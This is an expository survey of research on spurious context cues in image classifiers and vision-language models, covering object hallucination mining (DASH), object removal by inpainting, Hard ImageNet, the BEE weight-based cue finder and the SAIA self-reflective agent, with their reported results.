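For "bee", raising the feature lowered the class probability in five of the six photographs. One possible reason is that the probability comes from a softmax, so it can fall when the feature raises a rival class's score more than the target's.

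Augustin and colleagues tested two of the components from Spurious ImageNet for sufficiency by altering pictures of other classes to raise each component. Raising the one for "fireboat", which responds to water jets, increased the "fireboat" probability from 0.00 to 0.97 for a picture of a grey whale and from 0.22 to 0.99 for a pirate ship. With a component for "great white shark", the search changed the surface of the water around a fireboat and an alligator. This was enough to make "great white shark" the top label for both pictures, although neither showed any part of a shark, but the probabilities were only 0.29 and 0.41.

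### Asking a model whether it can see the object

An object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model, such as the multimodal models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, reports an object that is not in the picture. In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein looked for pictures that systematically cause such hallucinations. They asked the model whether it could see a given object and told it to answer only "yes" or "no".

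A false "yes" resembles a classifier's confident label for an image that doesn't contain the labeled class, but the "yes" is a clearer mistake because the model could have answered "no".

DASH uses an object detector, OWLv2, as the second model. The highest confidence among the detector's boxes is the estimate that the object is present. DASH looks for pictures where the vision-language model answers "yes" and this confidence is at most 0.1. The detector also steers the search, whereas DiffExplainer's automatic rule used a detector only after the search had finished.

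DASH has two ways of coming up with candidates:

- *DASH-LLM* asks a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for 50 descriptions of scenes in which the object would usually appear. The instructions forbid naming the object or any of its parts, and a second request removes descriptions that break this rule.
- *DASH-OPT* generates an image from each of these descriptions and then improves it with a search like DiG-IN's. The loss falls as the probability of "yes" rises and as the detector's confidence falls. The image generator is a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one denoising step, so a search of 25 rounds takes about a minute.

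The search can produce an image that differs greatly from the description. One description for "leopard" mentioned only the cracks in a rock, but the final image contained beads. For "bathtub", a description of a shelf of scented lotions led to an image of a person shopping for bath bombs.

DiG-IN had already shown why a description may not be enough. Augustin and colleagues studied a neuron in another ImageNet classifier that responded to a particular kind of water. Two images generated from a prompt with the word "water" produced activations of 0.02 and 2.12, so someone who tested only the word would have concluded that the neuron ignores water. Images from DiG-IN's search produced activations of 17.61 and 16.42.

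### From one generated image to a cluster of photographs

DASH uses the generated image, or the text description in the case of DASH-LLM, only as a query to retrieve the closest matches from ReLAION-5B, a cleaned-up version of LAION-5B. It keeps the matches for which the vision-language model outputs "yes" and the detector gives a low confidence. In a second round, it uses each of these photographs as a query to find more like it, and applies the same two conditions.

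DASH uses a similarity measure called DreamSim to remove near-duplicates, because up to 30% of LAION may consist of duplicated images. It then groups the remaining images, starting with one group for each photograph from the first round and repeatedly merging the two groups whose images are most alike on average, until no two groups are similar enough to merge.

The evidence therefore consists of real photographs, even though a generator helped to find them. DASH excludes strange generated images that have no counterpart on the web. A cluster also shows that the model makes the mistake on more than one picture. But DASH discards similar photographs for which the model correctly answered "no", so a cluster of 100 bath bomb photographs cannot show how often a bath bomb makes the model report a bathtub.

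Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one based on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. For 380 objects, it found more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 images, or about 50 images per cluster and 17 clusters per object for each model.

### Bath bombs, snowshoes and a hairstyle

Some of the clusters look like the context cues in earlier experiments, and others have little to do with an object's surroundings.

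| Object | Model | Photographs that got a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog sled | LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | Snowshoes and other winter gear |
| Dumbbell | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | Colourful exercise balls |
| Beehive | LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | Portraits, mostly of women |
| Bluehead, a fish | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | Blue furniture and interiors |
| Puck | PaliGemma | Stacked oranges and other round things |
| Apple | PaliGemma | Colourful wellington boots |

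Snowshoes and exercise balls often appear in the same places as the object. The portraits may come from the other meaning of "beehive", a hairstyle, and the blue furniture from the first half of the fish's name. These two look more like CLIP's mistakes with "space bar" and "waffle iron" than like a bias towards context. The oranges share only a round shape with the puck, and the boots have no obvious connection with apples.

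The images in a cluster don't always show what caused the model's error. DASH found many mountain landscapes for "ptarmigan", and Augustin and colleagues point to places such as Ptarmigan Peak and Ptarmigan Ridge. Photographs taken there would have the word in their captions but show no bird. But ptarmigans live in the mountains, so the landscape could equally be an ordinary context cue. Comparing the model's answers for "ptarmigan" with those for another mountain bird, one with no peaks named after it, could help separate these explanations. Photographs of mountains in regions with neither the bird nor a peak named after it would not separate them.

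The number of clusters also depends on how well a model has learned the object. In subsets of OpenImages with different object frequencies, all three models produced more hallucinations for rare objects than for common ones. This result is especially informative for PaliGemma because it was trained on a similar yes-or-no task on that dataset. A model trained on few examples of an object may not have learned what it looks like, and so may rely mostly on the setting and the name. DASH-OPT's advantage over DASH-LLM was greatest for common objects, whose remaining errors seem harder to predict from a description.

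Ordinary test sets did not reveal these mistakes. Augustin and colleagues took photographs that had fooled PaliGemma and looked up the most similar ones in two standard collections, COCO and Objects365. The model answered correctly on all of the similar photographs. COCO's training set has about 80,000 photographs and Objects365 has 1.7 million, so they argue that only a far larger collection will reveal such errors.

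### How often the detector was wrong

If the detector misses an object that is in the image, DASH counts a correct "yes" as a hallucination. To measure how often this happens, Augustin and colleagues checked ten random photographs per object from the DASH-OPT results for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of the photographs, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, such as an aerial view of a building that could be a barn or a house.

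The errors were concentrated in a few objects, and most objects had none in the sample. The detector overlooked small mountain bikes and some clearly visible pots and taps, did not count vans as cars, and failed on plush mice and coloured eggs. The 5.2% average therefore overstates the error rate for most clusters and understates it for a few.

The rate could also be higher for a better vision-language model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 retrieved photographs contain the object and the detector misses ten of them. The model answers "yes" to all ten and to 45 (5%) of the 900 photographs without the object. DASH keeps these 55 photographs, and 18% of them contain the object. If a better model answers "yes" to only nine (1%) of the 900, DASH keeps 19 photographs, and more than half contain the object, because the detector still misses ten while the model makes fewer mistakes.

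Missing labels have already affected POPE, a widely used test of object hallucination based on COCO's labels. PaliGemma answered "yes" in 137 of the 4,500 cases in which, according to the labels, the object was absent. Augustin and colleagues checked these 137 photographs and found the object in 35, while 31 were ambiguous. Only the remaining 71, about half, were clear mistakes by PaliGemma. The model also does not answer "yes" to everything, since it did so in only 3% of the cases.

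The detector can also report an object that isn't there. If it mistakes a flower for a bee, DASH discards the photograph and never records that the model made the same error. The manual check covered only the photographs that DASH kept, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Do other models make the same mistakes?

Augustin and colleagues used the photographs to build DASH-B, a benchmark covering 70 objects, with 1,341 photographs that lack the object and 1,341 that contain it. The photographs without the object had already caused hallucinations, so poor results are expected for the three models used in the search. The other models had no part in the search, so their false answers show how far the mistakes transfer to other models. The table gives some of the published results.

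| Model | "Yes" without the object | "Yes" with the object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | 39.8% | 90.1% |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 52.8% | 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion | 42.7% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion | 49.7% | 97.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B, used in the search | 73.6% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, used in the search | 69.9% | 93.4% |
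| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, used in the search | 89.6% | 96.9% |

Other models make many of the same mistakes. Even GPT-4o mini, the best of the 18 models on the leaderboard, gave a false "yes" for almost a quarter of the photographs. Larger models were not always better, since InternVL2.5 with 78 billion parameters did worse than the version with 26 billion. The small LLaVA-OneVision did well partly because it answered "yes" less often overall, which also made it miss more objects that were there.

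These percentages apply to photographs chosen for being misleading, so they are much higher than the rates to expect on ordinary pictures. The version of GPT-4o mini is also from July 2024, and better models have appeared since. Hosseini and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5 are more recent but come from different photographs and questions.

Augustin and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on the photographs that DASH found for it, and report fewer object hallucinations afterwards. Training on pictures where the right answer is "no" could also teach a model to answer "no" more often whatever the picture shows. The half of DASH-B that contains the objects can reveal this, because such a model would miss more of them. Like SpuFix, fine-tuning can directly correct only mistakes that a search has already found.

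### Removing the object from the photograph

In several recent studies, researchers erase the object from a photograph. This avoids DASH's main uncertainty, because they know what they removed, and it keeps the surroundings almost the same. However, the erased object can leave traces.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies how models locate objects that they really see, so it had to exclude cases in which the background alone was enough for a model to report the object. The study removed objects from COCO photographs, filled the gaps with a program called LaMa, and kept an object only if the model found it in the original and no longer found it after the removal. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 met this condition for all three models. The other 65% include objects that at least one model missed in the original photograph, as well as objects that at least one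 model still found after the removal. These two kinds of failure would have to be counted separately to give a hallucination rate.

How strongly the setting suggests the object also seems to affect false answers. *DO-Bench* (2026) reports that, consistently across models, false answers vary with this and with how easily the model can access the visual evidence. A false "yes" can therefore occur because the surroundings suggest the object, or because the picture is too small or unclear for the model to detect that the object is missing. In a snow scene with a dark smudge in the distance, both could contribute, and only a clear version of the same scene would show whether the snow is enough by itself.

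The cue can even be the rest of the object. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on pictures of objects that lack an essential part, like an aeroplane without its engines. The paper criticises earlier work for concentrating on small models, and finds that current models consistently report the missing part as present. Sometimes they also rejected an external tool's output. Here the aeroplane is the context, and the models recognise it correctly, so a test that asks only for the name of the main object would not reveal the mistake.

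## Testing a named cue with and without the object

Anyone who already suspects a cue can skip the search and take a photograph that shows both the object and the cue, remove one of them, and see whether the predicted label changes. Researchers erased objects to test image classifiers before they did so to test vision-language models, and they had to decide how to fill the erased area.

### What to put in the hole

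Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the edited photograph as

x̄ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + f ⊙ m

Here x is the original photograph, f is a filler image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask m is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, so the result has the photograph's pixels outside the hole and the filler's inside it. The usual fillers were flat grey, random noise and a blurred copy of the photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen instead used an inpainter, a network that takes the photograph and the mask and generates content that fits the surroundings. Their inpainter was trained on the same dataset as the classifier.

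Grey patches can lower a class probability because the network reacts to the patches themselves, rather than to the loss of what they cover. A ResNet-50 gave one photograph a "freight car" probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.003 when grey patches covered parts of the background and left the car in view, but it was 0.898 when the inpainter filled the same areas with plausible scenery. The drop is therefore not evidence that the network needed the background.

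Grey and blurred patches can also leave part of the object behind. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways and ran another classifier, Inception-v3, on the edited images.

| Where the bird was | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A blurred bird keeps its colours and a grey one keeps its outline, so some of these correct answers probably come from what is left of the bird.

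Agarwal and Nguyen treat lower accuracy as a sign of better removal. That is reasonable for drawing heatmaps, which was their purpose, but it doesn't suit a test for context cues. If reeds and water are enough for a classifier to label a picture "drake", removing the duck perfectly will leave the label unchanged. Noise gave the lowest accuracy although the bird's outline was still visible, so it may have confused the classifier, as the grey patches did with the freight car.

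Inpainting may put back the object it is meant to remove. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) decided against it in *Noise or Signal* because an inpainter might learn to complete a flower by adding an insect. Pennisi and colleagues later had a similar worry about the generator that drew bees. Agarwal and Nguyen also found that when their inpainter did the opposite task, keeping the bird and filling in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the background.

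### Photographs with only the background

Xiao and colleagues grouped many of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". To remove an object, they covered its bounding box with copies of a strip from the same photograph's background. This hides the object's outline, but the size of the covered area can still hint at the class. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black still classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

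Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40 to 50% of images correctly. This shows that ImageNet's backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that a network trained on whole photographs uses it. To test that, the researchers gave the tiled backgrounds to networks trained on whole photographs. Those trained on the nine classes got 42 to 46% right, while those trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes got only 12 to 21%.

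The researchers could not fully explain this difference. Training on finer classes helped slightly, and training on more photographs hardly helped. Another possible reason is that a network with 1,000 labels may have a more suitable label for an empty scene, such as "lakeside", which belongs to none of the nine classes.

They also tested the object without its usual background by pasting cut-out objects into other photographs. Pasting leaves rough edges, so they made two sets, one with backgrounds from the object's own class and one with backgrounds from random classes. Since both sets have rough edges, the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on 1,000 classes and 13 to 22 points for those trained on nine.

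For 35% of the test photographs, a network trained on the nine classes classified the full picture correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs the background to classify these photographs. The rough edges around the pasted objects probably explain some of the errors, since similar networks lost 6 to 11 points of accuracy even when the new background came from the right class.

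Some of the pasted images also lacked the target class but contained a different object. The researchers put objects that were not insects on backgrounds from insect photographs. The most effective background made a network label up to 52% of these objects "insect", but most insect backgrounds had much less effect.

These networks are now old. Even in 2020, the more accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but a wrong background misled them less often.

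### Removing the sled

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) focused on the 15 classes, including "dog sled", whose five labelled features were all spurious. Workers outlined the object in every photograph. The researchers then removed it by turning the object grey, turning its whole bounding box grey, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of background.

DeiT, a small vision transformer trained on the usual 1,000 classes, still predicted the original class for more than half of the validation photographs, whichever way the object was removed. The rate was several times higher than for 20 ImageNet classes that are more typical. The covered box leaves no outline of the object, so most of these predictions must come from the surroundings, and perhaps partly from the size of the box.

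The paper pools the 15 classes and gives no separate accuracy for "dog sled". The closest it comes is a ResNet-50 heatmap that highlights the dogs instead of the sled.

The researchers also gave each network a new final layer for just the 15 classes:

| Network | Full photograph | Grey object | Grey box | Covered box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

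These figures are higher, but they are weaker evidence of a harmful spurious feature because only 15 labels were available, and "dog sled" fits a picture of dogs in the snow much better than "snorkel" or "patio" does.

In another test, the researchers kept the object in the picture, added the same amount of noise either to the object or to the background, and compared the losses in accuracy. For the 15 classes, noise in the background often reduced accuracy more, so these networks seem to depend on the context even when the object is visible.

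The objects in these classes are also unusually small and often off-centre. *Corner Cases* later reported a similar pattern, in which an object's size and position correlated negatively with the strength of its background cues.

### Reading cues from a classifier's weights

Removing the sled leaves the dogs, the snow and the trees in the picture, so this can't show which of them the classifier uses. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes BEE, a method that names possible cues. BEE examines the classifier's weights instead of its mistakes, so it can find a cue even if no test photograph shows that cue without the object.

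The researchers add a final layer to CLIP that turns its encoding of a picture into class scores. The weights for each class start as CLIP's encoding of the class name, so the initial classifier is the zero-shot one that DiG-IN tested. Training on ImageNet then adjusts the weights to separate the classes better. If fire trucks often appear with firefighters, the weights for "fire truck" can move towards the encoding of "firemen".

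To get a list of possible cues, BEE captions the training photographs and extracts key phrases. A language model and a dictionary then remove any phrase that names a class. BEE scores each remaining phrase c for class k:

s(k,c) = w(k)·M(c) − min over k′ of w(k′)·M(c)

Here w(k) are the trained weights and M(c) is CLIP's encoding of the phrase. The second term is the phrase's lowest match with any class. In an invented example, "firemen" has a match of 0.30 with "fire truck" and a lowest match of 0.05, so it scores 0.25, while "sunny day" has 0.22 and 0.15, so it scores 0.07. A phrase that fits every class fairly well therefore ranks low.

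BEE then sorts the phrases by score and smooths the resulting curve, which usually drops steeply and then levels off. It keeps the phrases before the point where the curve is furthest below a straight line between its ends. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, but training the final layer takes about two minutes.

Păduraru and colleagues describe the method in terms of drift, but the formula contains only the final weights. As with "flower" and "bee", CLIP may have placed "firemen" close to "fire truck" before any training on ImageNet, so the phrase could score high even if the weights had hardly moved. Subtracting the same score computed with the initial weights would isolate the drift. The researchers acknowledge that BEE does not separate the dataset's influence from CLIP's.

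### Firemen and a peafowl

To test three of the cues, Păduraru and colleagues used FLUX.1 to generate 1,000 images for each prompt and checked them by hand. They put each cue next to an animal that has its own ImageNet class, and left out the object the cue was supposed to suggest. The classifier was CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Prompt | Labelled as the animal | Labelled as the absent object |
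|---|---|---|
| A peafowl | 100% | "Fire truck": 0% |
| Firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | "Fire truck": 93.4% |
| A Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | "American lobster": 0% |
| Shrimp and pasta near the dog | 10.6% | "American lobster": 37.2% |
| A Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | "Crossword": 0% |
| A man reading a newspaper with the dog in his lap | 0.9% | "Crossword": 36.6% |

The images with firemen are class-absent images for "fire truck", and in one way they are a harder test than a picture of firemen alone. ImageNet has no label for a firefighter, so any label a classifier gives a picture of only firemen is wrong. These images also showed peafowl, so "peafowl" was a correct label, but the classifier still chose "fire truck" more than nine times out of ten.

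The other two examples are less clear. Shrimp look somewhat like lobsters, so the label could come from the shrimp's appearance and not from what usually surrounds a lobster. A newspaper can contain a crossword, and it might be hard to rule out that a generated image shows one.

The same images also affected networks unrelated to CLIP. Every network in the main comparison recognised all the peafowl when the images contained no firemen. With firemen, accuracy fell to 30.1% for a ResNet-50, 55.9% for a large vision transformer and 81.5% for a Swin transformer. This suggests that the effect comes at least partly from ImageNet. However, these figures include only correct answers, and some of the errors may have been labels other than "fire truck", for instance because the peafowl was smaller in the picture.

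The results show that firemen can be enough for the classifier to assign the "fire truck" label. They don't show whether it would recognise a fire truck without firemen, because the experiment included no such images.

### An agent that tests its own guesses

BEE scores a fixed list of phrases once. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, let a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose cues and revise them after seeing the results. They call the system SAIA. It works in rounds:

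1. The agent looks at the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores for the class and lists possible cues.
2. It writes short programs that generate or edit images, runs the classifier on them and settles on one explanation.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the explanation is right and ten that should score low.
4. An image generator draws them, and the classifier scores them.
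5. If the two groups' average scores are too close together, the agent examines the images and begins another round.

In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears in educational settings. It changed its explanation after the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and a run that reaches the limit of ten costs about $3.

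Both groups of images in step 3 contain the object, a teddy bear, and differ only in setting. Comparing them tests whether the cue raises the score when the object is present. The agent could generate a classroom without a teddy bear in step 2, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

### Classifiers with a planted cue

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models that they built to rely on known cues, much as DEXTER's face classifiers had a planted gender imbalance. The cues are of 18 kinds, such as the colour of a bus, the setting of a bird or the gender of the person wearing an apron.

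They did not train these models on skewed data. Each one combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the cue. If the detector finds no object, the output is a low random score. If it finds the object and the cue is present, the output is the detector's score. If the cue is missing, the model reduces that score by an amount that depends on a number α. The paper calls α a multiplication factor but also says that higher values mean stronger reliance, so the model presumably multiplies by 1 − α. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, with α = 0.9 and an invented detector score of 0.80, the results would be:

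| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | 0.80 |
| Bird in a wood | 0.08 |
| Beach without a bird | Low, random |
| Wood without a bird | Low, random |

An empty beach never gets a high score unless the detector makes a mistake. By design, none of the 130 models has a harmful spurious feature, so a search using images without the target class would find nothing wrong with them. The benchmark therefore tests whether the agent can find a cue that the model needs for a high score, but not whether it would notice that flowers alone are enough for a high "bee" score. DiffExplainer and Spurious ImageNet were not designed to find cues that a model needs.

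Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two explanations was closer to the planted one. When the planted reliance was strong, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's explanations to those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This advantage is modest, and the comparison doesn't measure how often SAIA named the right cue. A second measure counts how many generated images score high or low as the explanation predicts. This count rose over the rounds, including for unusual cues such as an apron that matters only when a man wears it.

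Ten more models each had two cues. Five gave a high score only if both cues were present, for example a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both cues in four of them. The other five gave a high score if either cue was present, and SAIA found both in only one. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops once it has found one cue that works. Without the self-evaluation, the same agent never found both. Five models of each kind are too few for precise rates.

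They also ran the agent on two existing models and checked its explanations on real photographs. YOLOv8, an object detector, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. CLIP's scores for "teacher" barely differed, at 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one. Even a larger difference would be hard to call a bias, because a classroom is often the only visible sign that somebody is a teacher.

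### A fire hydrant with and without the street

In an example covering all four combinations of object and cue, Hosseini and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 whether a picture contained a fire hydrant. The table shows how often it answered "yes". For pictures without a hydrant, they compare the rates with and without the cue, and r is the lower of the two.

| | Street scene | Other setting, such as a warehouse |
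|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 96% | 83% |
| No hydrant | 7 × r | r |

The bottom row shows that a street makes a false "yes" more likely, but not that a street is usually enough to cause one. If r were 1%, the model would report a hydrant in only 7% of streets without one.

The hydrant in the warehouse, like the cow on the beach, tests whether the model needs the cue. If Llama 3.2 needed the street, its rate in the warehouse would be close to r, but it was 83%. The model therefore usually recognises the hydrant without the street, although the unusual setting seems to lower its rate by 13 percentage points.

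The loss can be larger. For GPT-4o mini on photographs from COCO, recognition fell from 88.0% with each object's most influential cue to 67.6% without it. As with the false answers, choosing the strongest cue for each object probably exaggerates the effect.

Photographs also vary in ways other than the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller, darker or partly hidden. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a paper on how recognition changes with unusual backgrounds, avoids these differences by cutting out the object and placing it on plain black, plain white or random noise. Coarse patterns in the noise are stronger than fine ones, as they are in natural photographs.

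The object's pixels stay the same on all three backgrounds, but the backgrounds are unnatural. The freight car's probability fell to 0.003 even though the car was still in view, so a low score for a hydrant on black would not prove that the classifier depends on seeing a street. Pasting the same hydrant into a warehouse and into a different street, as Xiao and colleagues did with their nine classes, would change only the setting and keep the object and its rough edges the same.
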